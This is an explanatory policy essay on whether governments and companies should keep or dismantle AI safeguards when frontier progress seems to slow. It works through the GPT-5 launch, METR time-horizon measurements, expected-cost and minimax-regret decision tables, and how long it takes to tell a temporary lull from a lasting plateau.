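# Mistaking a temporary AI slowdown for a lasting plateau: how the costs of error compare

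## What has to be decided when AI progress seems to slow?

An AI slowdown is a fall in the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve, whatever its cause or length. Investors may pull back, a training method may yield smaller gains, chips or electricity may run short, or governments may make developers wait. For a while these causes look much the same from outside, because new models seem only a little better than the old ones. Legislators, officials and company managers then have to decide whether to keep or wind down the rules, testing teams and safeguards they set up because they expected AI to become much more capable soon. They have to choose before anyone knows whether the slowdown will last.

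In a *temporary slowdown*, progress later resumes at its earlier pace or faster. In a *lasting plateau*, frontier capability (what the best existing systems can do) stays roughly level for the period that policy plans for. A company that budgets two years ahead could therefore sensibly treat a three-year flat stretch as lasting, while a legislature writing a statute for the next decade should treat the same stretch as temporary. Progress might also resume at a slower pace than before. Government scenario exercises treat that as a separate trajectory, meaning the path AI capability takes over the coming years.

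*Preparedness* means the laws, institutions, staff, tests and company safeguards kept ready for more capable AI. Examples include a law that makes developers report serious incidents, a government institute that tests whether new models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a company team with the power to hold back a dangerous release. The *carrying cost* is what preparedness costs each year in salaries, paperwork, and products that are delayed or never released.

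### The four outcomes

If a government maintains its preparedness and the slowdown proves temporary, it will have paid for that preparedness through a quiet period, but its inspectors, tests and reporting channels will already be working when more capable systems start to arrive. If the plateau lasts, the government keeps paying for protection against systems that never come. Some of that spending is still useful, because models already on the market can also do harm. But much of the apparatus no longer has a purpose, and the rules may have needlessly delayed useful products.

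Now suppose the government dismantles its preparedness. If the plateau lasts, this is probably the right choice, because it saves the carrying cost and gives up little. If progress resumes, the government faces more capable systems without the staff, legal powers or tests it once had, and has to rebuild them while those systems spread. The extra harm people suffer as a result is the *loss from being unprepared*.

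Decision-makers can err by keeping preparedness too long or by dismantling it too early. Dismantling too early may well do far more harm, as many people who worry about advanced AI take to be obvious, but that claim needs an argument about the sizes and probabilities of the losses. The expense of staying prepared is easier to see, because it appears in every annual budget. The loss from being unprepared is uncertain, arrives late if it arrives at all, and may fall on people who had no part in the decision. Dismantling also takes very little effort. A legislature can let a law lapse, a ministry can leave posts unfilled, and a company can move its safety staff to product work, all without anyone announcing a change of policy.

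### Why a lull breeds complacency

The policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) described the political side of this problem in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, before there had been much of a lull. Leicht saw two likely routes to a plateau. The first was that investors might lose patience, because developers needed ever more expensive computing power to keep capabilities rising and frontier AI had not yet turned a substantial profit. The second was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might be poorly suited to some important tasks, such as those that require more independence. Switching to a different approach would then interrupt the flow of breakthroughs and new products.

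In either case, Leicht argued, few striking new capabilities or harms would appear for a while, and the political appetite for regulation would shrink. Industry would press harder to cut guardrails, arguing that this could get progress moving again. Leicht also argued that a plateau could damage the credibility of advocates of precaution, who had often made their case by predicting fast-growing risks. A plateau would seem to refute those predictions, so policymakers may come to distrust the measures, the people who proposed them, and whatever those people propose next. Leicht compared this to the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf does eventually come. Meanwhile, Leicht warned, future risks can build up unnoticed.

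Leicht also expected any plateau to be temporary. As long as some progress continued, cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms would eventually make investment attractive again. This is plausible, but it depends on that continued progress and includes no date for the recovery. Leicht would be right whether the recovery took two years or fifteen, but for most policy purposes a fifteen-year slowdown is a lasting plateau. The argument is therefore a reason to expect progress to pick up again, but a rather weaker reason to keep every safeguard in place until it does.

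Leicht therefore advised advocates to hedge their forecasts and say openly that plateaus are possible. Governments, in Leicht's view, should put their effort into expertise, tools and access to information about the field, which stay useful in many possible futures, rather than rely on a fixed set of rules that assumes one of them.

### The GPT-5 launch of August 2025

A year later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which tested at least half of this argument. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had persuaded many people that AI was moving faster than they thought. Expectations for GPT-5 were high, and OpenAI raised them further. *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the model as the company's smartest, fastest and most useful yet. *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that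 using it felt like talking to a "PhD-level expert in any topic". Altman also called it a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The launch of GPT-5 went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning and set tight usage limits. The router, which sends each request to one of several models of different strength, malfunctioned. The model also looked ordinary beside its rivals. The day after the release, *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, noted that GPT-5 performed about as well as OpenAI's existing o3 model on several coding tests and well below xAI's Grok 4 on a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, declared that the plateau had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive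 scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, spoke of diminishing returns.

The press took up the theme within days. On 11 August, The Conversation (2025) asked in a headline whether AI had just plateaued. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a rebuttal from later that month, quotes similar headlines from New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that by 24 August Marcus was attributing a wobble in technology shares to disappointment over GPT-5, though he allowed that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model".

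In his New Yorker article *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport attributes the leaps made by GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Companies got dramatically better results by making the models and the text collections bigger. After GPT-4 that approach began to produce smaller gains, so companies turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport thinks this gives better products and higher test scores, but not the broad jumps in ability that the industry's leaders kept promising.

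Researchers at the institute Epoch AI drew a different conclusion from much the same facts. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute, meaning fewer arithmetic operations in training, than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-number version of GPT had used roughly a hundred times more than the last. Epoch AI attributes the change to new post-training techniques that let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI had neither the time nor the data to apply those techniques to a much larger model, so it applied them to a smaller one.

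If that is right, GPT-5 could not show that scaling had stopped working, because OpenAI had not scaled up. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* describes the model as a refinement that would previously have been called something like GPT-4.5. People judged it by the number in its name. GPT-5 is a clear example of a *false plateau signal*, which is evidence that suggests a plateau but does not reflect the true state of frontier progress.

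The main evidence that progress had continued came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR records how long human experts take to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Obsolete cites METR's earlier figures of five minutes for GPT-4 and nine seconds for GPT-3.

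Epoch AI calculated that the time horizon grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found both gains consistent with the long-run trend. The later gain was smaller but took 29 months rather than 34. Assuming steady growth within each period, the horizon doubled about every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend".

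This answers the claim that capability had stopped rising, at least for software work. It is a weaker answer to another of the sceptics' complaints, because test performance can stay on trend while the benefit to customers lags well behind. Marcus had told Newport that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones, whatever their scores. METR's own research that August gave this some support, finding that AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed further repair before anyone could use it.

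### The reaction in Washington

On Saturday 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, published a long post on X titled "A best case scenario for AI?". Later accounts tend to omit the question mark. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarised the post the next day, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full. Sacks began by declaring that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning predictions of a rapid take-off in which the leading model improves itself, leaves all others behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models had instead clustered around similar scores, and that the companies kept overtaking one another.

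Sacks did not claim that AI had plateaued. In his post, he praised strong improvement across the leading companies and conceded that the situation could change. The clustering of those companies is fair evidence against a single runaway leader, but poor evidence about speed, because several companies can improve quickly at the same time. Transformer worried that the lasting damage from the launch would be a "false sense of security" among people like Sacks. His post comes close to the reaction Leicht had predicted, in which one failed forecast discredits a whole group of forecasters, although some people had really made the forecast Sacks attacked.

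There is no good evidence that GPT-5's disappointing launch changed policy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, feared that it would give Washington a false picture of AI and lead to poor decisions. But Mowshowitz rejected a suggestion in the Financial Times that officials had turned to promoting American chips and models because they no longer worried about AGI. The administration had been chasing market share for months before GPT-5, and the launch only gave it a new talking point. Still, the impression that GPT-5 had failed spread quickly. Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, on how many people in Washington who barely used AI were soon asking what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure.

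The episode tests only Leicht's argument about perception. There was no real plateau, so it cannot show how long one would last.

### Where progress stands in December 2026

Frontier AI is not on a plateau now, and progress is fast. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page, the model ranked first of 136 on Epoch's general capability index at release and has since fallen to 71st of 242. It scored 22% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, where the best score is now 100%. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours, because its tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models properly. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).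 On 4 December Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before any refinement, and lower is better. The loss has kept falling over time, as it has at OpenAI.

What to do in the next apparent lull is still an open question, and AI companies may cause that lull themselves. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers adopt common limits on measures such as loss, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Such a scheme would deliberately produce temporary slowdowns, in which frontier capability would stay near a limit, perhaps for months, and then rise again. An official who saw only the public releases during a pause would have little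 evidence to distinguish it from a lasting plateau, and might have to decide that year whether to renew a testing budget.

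## How do the costs of the two mistakes compare in a decision table?

Suppose that AI progress seems to have slowed, and a government has to decide whether to keep running its AI testing institute and enforcing its incident-reporting law for another two years. Doing so costs 1 unit a year, so the total carrying cost, K, is 2. If the government drops both and progress resumes within the two years, the loss from being unprepared, L, is 20. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A unit could stand for a billion dollars, or for some mixture of money, health and security. Assume for now that keeping both would prevent all of the harm.

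| Cost of each choice | Progress resumes within two years | The plateau lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep preparedness | 2 | 2 |
| Dismantle it | 20 | 0 |

Neither option costs less in both columns, so the choice depends on p, the probability that the slowdown is temporary. Keeping preparedness costs 2 whatever happens. Dismantling it costs 20 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost (the probability-weighted average) is 20p. Keeping therefore costs less on average when p is above 0.10, or in general when p > K/L. A minister who is 85% sure that the plateau will last should still keep preparedness, even though the money will probably bring no benefit, because dismantling has an expected cost of 0.15 × 20 = 3, compared with 2 for keeping.

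Weather forecasters have used this model for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply it to a regional governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. If evacuation costs a tenth of what the storm would otherwise destroy, the governor should order it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. Users of weather forecasts can check after a season whether the rule saved them money. There have been too few AI slowdowns for anyone to do that, so p is a judgement based on very few past cases. Also, p is the chance of a recovery within two years, not of the eventual recovery that Leicht expected.

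### How much of the loss preparedness prevents

The assumption that preparedness prevents all of the harm is far too optimistic. Ministers can ignore a testing institute's finding of a dangerous capability, or a reporting law can cover the wrong companies. Let e be the share of the loss that preparedness averts. If e is 0.25 and progress resumes, a government that kept preparedness still suffers three quarters of the loss. Its total loss is 2 + 15 = 17, compared with 20 if it had dismantled everything.

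The expected cost of keeping is now K + p(1 − e)L, and the expected cost of dismantling is still pL. Keeping is cheaper when peL > K, which gives a threshold of

p > K/(eL).

With e at 0.25, the threshold is 2/(0.25 × 20) = 0.40, four times as high as before. The minister who gave progress a 15% chance of resuming should now dismantle preparedness, because keeping it costs 2 and averts an expected loss of only 0.75. If e falls below 0.10, the threshold exceeds 1, and keeping preparedness costs more than it averts even when progress is certain to resume.

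Whether dismantling too early is much the worse mistake therefore depends on K, L and e together. If L is ten times larger, at 200, but e is ten times smaller, at 0.025, the threshold is still 0.40. Someone who believes an unprepared society would face a catastrophe can still favour closing the testing institute if they think it would hardly help.

e may also be lower when L is higher. Advocates of preparedness tend to argue for a higher L by describing the worst things advanced AI could do, but ordinary safeguards often do least in those cases. A reporting law might work well against a run of AI-assisted frauds and do almost nothing about a system its developers could no longer control. An argument that takes L from the second case and e from the first exaggerates the law's benefit, perhaps by a lot.

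### Choosing without a trusted probability

Some people would refuse to put a number on p. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them, and gives AI as a possible example. He doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the chance that AI produces horrific harm within fifty years is 10% or 60%. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, warns against "incredible certitude", the habit of giving exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. A minister who announces that p is 0.15 may well be making this mistake.

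Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without probabilities. *Regret* is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded on the trajectory that occurs. Savage (1972) calls this difference "loss", but "regret" is the usual term. The decision-maker works out the regret of every choice on every trajectory, then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

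| Regret of each choice | Progress resumes | The plateau lasts | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep preparedness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismantle it | 18 | 0 | 18 |

If progress resumes, a government that dismantled preparedness incurs a cost of 20 instead of 2, a regret of 18. If the plateau lasts, keeping preparedness leads to a regret of 2, because dismantling would have cost nothing. The rule therefore favours keeping whenever L is more than twice K. When effectiveness, e, is included, the condition becomes eL > 2K. With e at 0.25, the largest regrets are 2 for keeping and 3 for dismantling, so the rule still narrowly favours keeping.

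Minimax regret is easy to confuse with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Suppose preparedness averts only 2.1 of the 20 units of loss. The worst outcome is then 19.9 with preparedness and 20 without it, so a government that follows maximin keeps preparedness, accepting a certain loss of 2 to improve its worst case by 0.1. A government that follows minimax regret dismantles preparedness, because the largest regret is 2 for keeping it and 0.1 for dismantling it.

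Savage gives the example of a person who suspects a ladder is defective. Under maximin, the person throws the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest it is sound, because the worst outcome of using it is still a fall. Savage thought this absurd. A government that followed maximin would likewise keep its safeguards until it could completely rule out a recovery, however strong the evidence for a plateau.

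Savage's defence of minimax regret is practical. If a challenger claims, from long experience or a broker's tip, that another choice is better, the person using the rule can reply that their own choice cannot lose them more than a small, known amount, while the challenger's could lose them far more. Savage thought this reply persuasive only when that maximum is small compared with what the alternative could lose in circumstances that common sense does not dismiss. The reply is a good one when the regrets are 2 and 18, but it has very little force when they are 2 and 3.

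The rule can also settle disagreements. Savage considers a group, such as a jury, whose members share the same values but disagree about the facts. In a cabinet, one minister may be certain that AI progress will resume and another equally certain that it will not. The first sees dismantling as an error of 18, while the second sees keeping as an error of only 2 and might reasonably give way. Savage recognised that the rule is "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it, so one minister who expects progress to resume could outweigh twenty who do not.

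Minimax regret is also less neutral about probability than it appears. With two choices and two trajectories, it always gives the same answer as assuming that p is one half, because eL > 2K is equivalent to K/(eL) < 0.5. Sunstein rejects the assumption of equal probabilities as arbitrary, and someone with good reason to think a plateau is 90% likely to last would ignore that knowledge by using the rule. Savage made a similar point with an even-money bet that American cars would have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970. The regrets on each side are equal, so someone following the rule would toss a coin, although almost anyone would have thought it sensible to bet against the change.

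Another objection, which Savage credits to Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones, even if nobody would choose the new one. In the case where e is 0.25, keeping preparedness narrowly wins. The government could also consider a reckless third policy of dismantling preparedness and subsidising the rapid spread of existing models, which gains 2 units if the plateau lasts and loses 30 if progress resumes. This improves the best result under a plateau by 2, so the largest regret from keeping rises to 4, while the largest regret from plain dismantling stays at 3. Adding the reckless policy therefore makes plain dismantling win. Savage replied that nobody should expect the rule to find the best choice, since it is "at best a rule of thumb".

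### When one scenario swamps the others

Minimax regret depends heavily on which scenarios the table includes. Suppose that e is 0.15, so that preparedness averts 3 of the 20 units of loss. The largest regret is then 2 for keeping preparedness and 1 for dismantling it, so the government dismantles it. If a third trajectory is added, on which progress resumes so violently that an unprepared society loses 2,000 units, and preparedness would again avert 15% of the loss, the largest regret from dismantling rises to 298. The government then keeps preparedness, and would do so at any cost below 150 units. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so the new trajectory changes the decision even if it is very unlikely.

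Researchers who use the rule seriously therefore put much of their effort into choosing the scenarios. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) compares forty-three policies across every combination of six climate models and seven discount rates, which determine how much weight future harms get today. The results favour a relatively low discount rate. The six models come from an established science, so there is some reason to think that even the worst of them is plausible. AI policy has no comparable set of models for how progress might resume.

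In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) argue that either including a scenario or excluding it is too rigid. They give each scenario a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list, and multiply its regrets by that weight. With a weight of 0.01, the regret of 298 falls to 2.98, which is still more than 2, so the government keeps preparedness. With a weight of 0.005, the regret falls to 1.49 and the government dismantles it.

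Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to one, so a person can give one scenario more weight without giving the others less. They also keep a single extreme scenario from automatically determining the decision. But Dominitz and Manski accept that choosing the weights is subjective, and it is hard to see how a minister would defend choosing 0.01 over 0.005.

The expected-cost rule has a version of the same problem. As L grows, the threshold K/(eL) shrinks towards zero, so a large enough disaster justifies any expense, however small its probability. If L is 200 million units and preparedness would avert all of it, a one-in-ten-million chance gives an expected loss of 20, ten times the cost of preparedness. If the chance is one in ten billion, the expected loss is only 0.02. No evidence about AI could distinguish those two probabilities, yet the decision depends on which is right.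 The standard objection to precautionary arguments from tiny probabilities of huge losses is that they favour whoever imagines the largest disaster and depend on the numbers people know least about.

Some writers go further and treat human extinction as an infinite loss, so that any probability of it above zero would decide the matter. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept this logic but doubt that it settles much. They argue that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be as "infinite" as its risks. If both are infinite, comparing them can't show which choice is better.

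Winter and Bullock are more modest about probability in their own argument for preparedness. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers, and they say that even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, the remaining 5% would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation". Taken literally, this means the measures are worth 20,000 times their cost if they work. The essay gives no calculation to support that figure, but the argument hardly needs one, because at a 5% chance of success, a benefit just over 20 times the cost is enough, and 5% is not a tiny probability. They also restrict the proposal to measures that would barely burden AI companies, which keeps K low, and concede that most of it would be redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI were clearly not approaching.

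People can misjudge precautions when they consider the size of a disaster but forget the cost of acting. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, describes US vice-president Dick Cheney's doctrine that even a 1% chance that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction left no choice but to act. Under the expected-cost rule, a 1% chance justifies action only if the loss it would avert is more than a hundred times the cost of acting. War is very expensive and can cause disasters of its own.

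Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow AI development if safety requires it. Carlsmith also admits that restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a backlash. If keeping preparedness had even a 1% chance of causing a loss of 2,000 units, its expected cost would rise by 20, enough to make dismantling the better choice at any p in the original table. But Carlsmith's worries are mainly about international limits on AI development, and it is much harder to see how a testing institute or a reporting law could do that much damage.

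### What bounded estimates can settle

Governments can often give a range for a number they cannot estimate exactly. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

In the AI case, the benefit of keeping preparedness is peL. If officials agree that p is at least 0.25, e at least 0.5 and L at least 20, the benefit is at least 2.5, which exceeds the carrying cost of 2, so they should keep it. If they agree that p is at most 0.2, e at most 0.3 and L at most 30, the benefit is at most 1.8, and they should dismantle it. Wider ranges may not settle the choice. If p could be from 0.05 to 0.3, e from 0.25 to 0.75 and L from 10 to 40, the benefit is between 0.125 and 9, so it could be above or below the carrying cost.

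Someone who wants to keep preparedness therefore only has to defend lower limits, while someone who wants to dismantle it has to defend an upper limit on the worst that could happen. With AI, that is the hardest limit to agree on. But without some limit on L, the problem of tiny probabilities returns. If L is at most 1,000, a carrying cost of 2 is justified only if p is at least 0.002, even when preparedness works perfectly, so more remote possibilities can't justify it. A person who thinks extinction is a realistic outcome will reject the limit, and the disagreement is then about L rather than how to decide.

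There is still a reasonable case for leaning towards caution. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for precautions against worst cases, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much an unlikely catastrophe matters, and because politicians put off spending when the costs are immediate and the benefits distant. Both are reasons to expect governments to dismantle preparedness too readily. Sunstein's 2024 article adds that money is finite, so a society that spent heavily on every conceivable catastrophe could have nothing left for a very bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening. AI safeguards therefore have to do more than pass the test on their own, because they compete with vaccines and flood defences for funding.

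### Learning, partial cuts and rebuilding

The government in the table chooses once, for two years, and learns nothing during that time. A real government could keep its testing institute for six months, see whether new models improve, and then decide again. The table omits the value of that chance to learn, which is greater when a wrong decision is hard to reverse.

The table also lets the government keep only all of its preparedness or none of it. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a formula for the smallest achievable maximum regret when a planner can mix two choices, which is the product of their largest regrets divided by the sum. For regrets of 2 and 18, this is 1.8, slightly better than the 2 from keeping everything, and the government achieves it by keeping 90% of its preparedness. If e is 0.25 and the regrets are 2 and 3, it should keep only 60%, which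 lowers its largest regret from 2 to 1.2.

This assumes that costs and protection shrink in proportion, which they rarely do. Half a reporting law may be useless, while a few experienced testers may provide most of the value of a large team. A government would do better to compare its measures one by one. If a reporting duty costs 0.1 and averts 5% of the loss of 20, its threshold is 0.10. A government could sensibly keep that duty while cutting a package whose threshold is 0.40.

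A government that has dismantled its preparedness can try to rebuild it. Suppose that rebuilding costs 3 and comes in time to avert 60% of the loss. Being caught unprepared then costs 3 + 8 = 11 instead of 20, and the threshold in the original table rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. Winter and Bullock expect rebuilding to be slow, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers take years. If it takes longer than the two years in the table, L stays at 20 and the threshold at 0.10.

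## How long does it take to tell a temporary slowdown from a lasting plateau?

Under fairly favourable assumptions, it takes about ten months to establish that AI progress has slowed to half its earlier pace, and several years to become confident that it will stay slow. More precise measurements of progress would reveal a slowdown sooner, but judging how long it will last depends on how long slowdowns usually last, and there is very little evidence about that.

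### How people measure the pace

The simplest measure is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Scores have a maximum, so gains shrink as models approach it, which researchers call saturation. In August 2025, New Scientist suggested that progress was slowing, based partly on scores from HumanEval, a set of coding problems. According to Obsolete, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gain of 67 points, because only 33 were left. Counting failures gives a very different impression, since the share of unsolved problems fell from 33% to 6.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder coding test, the score rose from 2.8% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to 65% for GPT-5.

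Harder tests help only for a while, because benchmarks meant to challenge models for years now approach their ceilings within months, according to *The State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026). Scores also depend on the software around the model. Benaich cites a controlled study in which better tools, context and feedback raised GLM-5.1's score on 100 coding problems from 52.5% to 65.5%, with no change to the model. A tester with poor tools could therefore record a plateau that better-equipped users would not see.

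The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. This lets researchers compare old and new models even if they took few of the same tests. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index has no outside unit. Nobody can say how much more useful a model becomes when it gains ten points, so a steady rise in points could accompany a slowing, steady or accelerating rise in what people can do with AI.

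METR's time horizon does have a natural unit, human working time. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026, a 180-fold rise, or one doubling about every three months. It cautions that these figures apply to software tasks at partial reliability. METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

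The apparent pace depends heavily on the starting date. Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes too. From that date, the rise to 12 hours took 35 months instead of 23, so the horizon doubled every 4.7 months on average. If both 4-minute figures are right, the horizon hardly moved in the year to March 2024. Anyone extrapolating from that year alone would have forecast a plateau just before the horizon rose 180-fold.

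The same multiple of human task time can also represent different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved as much as its predecessor did could show a smaller multiple because its gains came on tasks longer than about 30 minutes.

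### Noise, gaps and changes of test

The time horizons of the strongest models are very uncertain. In a research note, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 using only tasks it had never made public, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That difference equals about three months of progress if horizons double every four months, and almost all of it came from a handful of tasks. METR also tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, it made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9.

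In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model. The April 2026 essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR's tests would show that Claude Mythos was better than Opus 4.5 but fail to distinguish it from Opus 4.6.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. METR may have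 given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope, but outsiders lack the data to check.

Changes to the test also make the trend harder to read. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and added harder tasks in November. It also skips some models. In May, it listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not reported. Its public chart stopped at Claude Mythos that month and was not updated for half a year. Someone who followed only that chart would have seen no progress during those six months, even though AI was improving fast.

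Model releases are uneven. Benaich found Anthropic's Opus 5 worse to work with than the earlier Opus 4.6, and thought that Opus 5.5 made up the lost ground. A company setting its safety budget just after Opus 5 could easily have mistaken one weak release for the start of a plateau. Large jumps can also mislead, because a return to ordinary growth afterwards can look like a slowdown. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models in several ways and suspected that a single big jump and moderately faster growth afterwards explained what METR had presented as a change of pace.

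### How long detection takes

Suppose developers release one frontier model every two months and the time horizon has been doubling every four months. Growth then halves, from 0.25 doublings a month to 0.125. Each measurement has a typical error of half a doubling, which is consistent with METR's estimate that its confidence intervals often extend a factor of 2 in both directions. An analyst fits a straight line to the models released since the change and compares its slope with the old trend.

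The standard error of the slope, which measures its uncertainty, is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²,

where σ is the typical error of a measurement, t is each model's release date in months and t̄ is the average date. For six models released at months 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average is 5 and the squared distances from it add up to 70. The standard error is 0.5/√70, or about 0.060. The shortfall of 0.125 is 2.1 times as large, just above the conventional standard of two. With five models it is only 1.6 times as large. The analyst therefore needs six models, or ten months.

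Even then, random error could hide the slowdown. With six models, the analyst has only a slightly better than even chance of finding a shortfall of two standard errors. Finding it nine times in ten takes eight models and fourteen months. A complete stop takes only four models and six months to detect, because the shortfall is twice as large. More frequent releases help only a little. With one model a month, the analyst would still need about nine months, because the precision of the estimated slope depends heavily on the time between the first and last models. If the typical error is a full doubling, roughly what Cotra's interval implies for Opus 4.6, the time needed to detect a halving of the growth rate rises to eighteen months.

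These figures assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly, knows when the slowdown began and can use the same test throughout. METR's test did not stay the same for ten months in 2026. Access to company records does not remove the problem either. METR staff examined confidential data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

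Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, so early data give little warning of a plateau. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and small differences in the early points would produce very different estimated ceilings.

### Why detection does not settle duration

Now suppose that progress has stopped completely and everyone agrees that it has. Before the stop, an analyst gave a 20% chance that any such plateau would be lasting. The analyst also thinks that temporary lulls average two years and have a constant hazard, meaning that a lull is equally likely to end in any given month however long it has already continued. The proportion of temporary lulls still going after t years is then e^(−t/2), and by Bayes' rule the chance that the plateau is lasting is

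0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/2)).

At six months, when the stop is first detectable at two standard errors, the chance of a lasting plateau is 24%, hardly more than the analyst believed at the start. After one year it is still only 29%, because 61% of temporary lulls would also have lasted that long. It reaches 53% after three years, and the analyst would have to wait almost nine years to be 95% sure.

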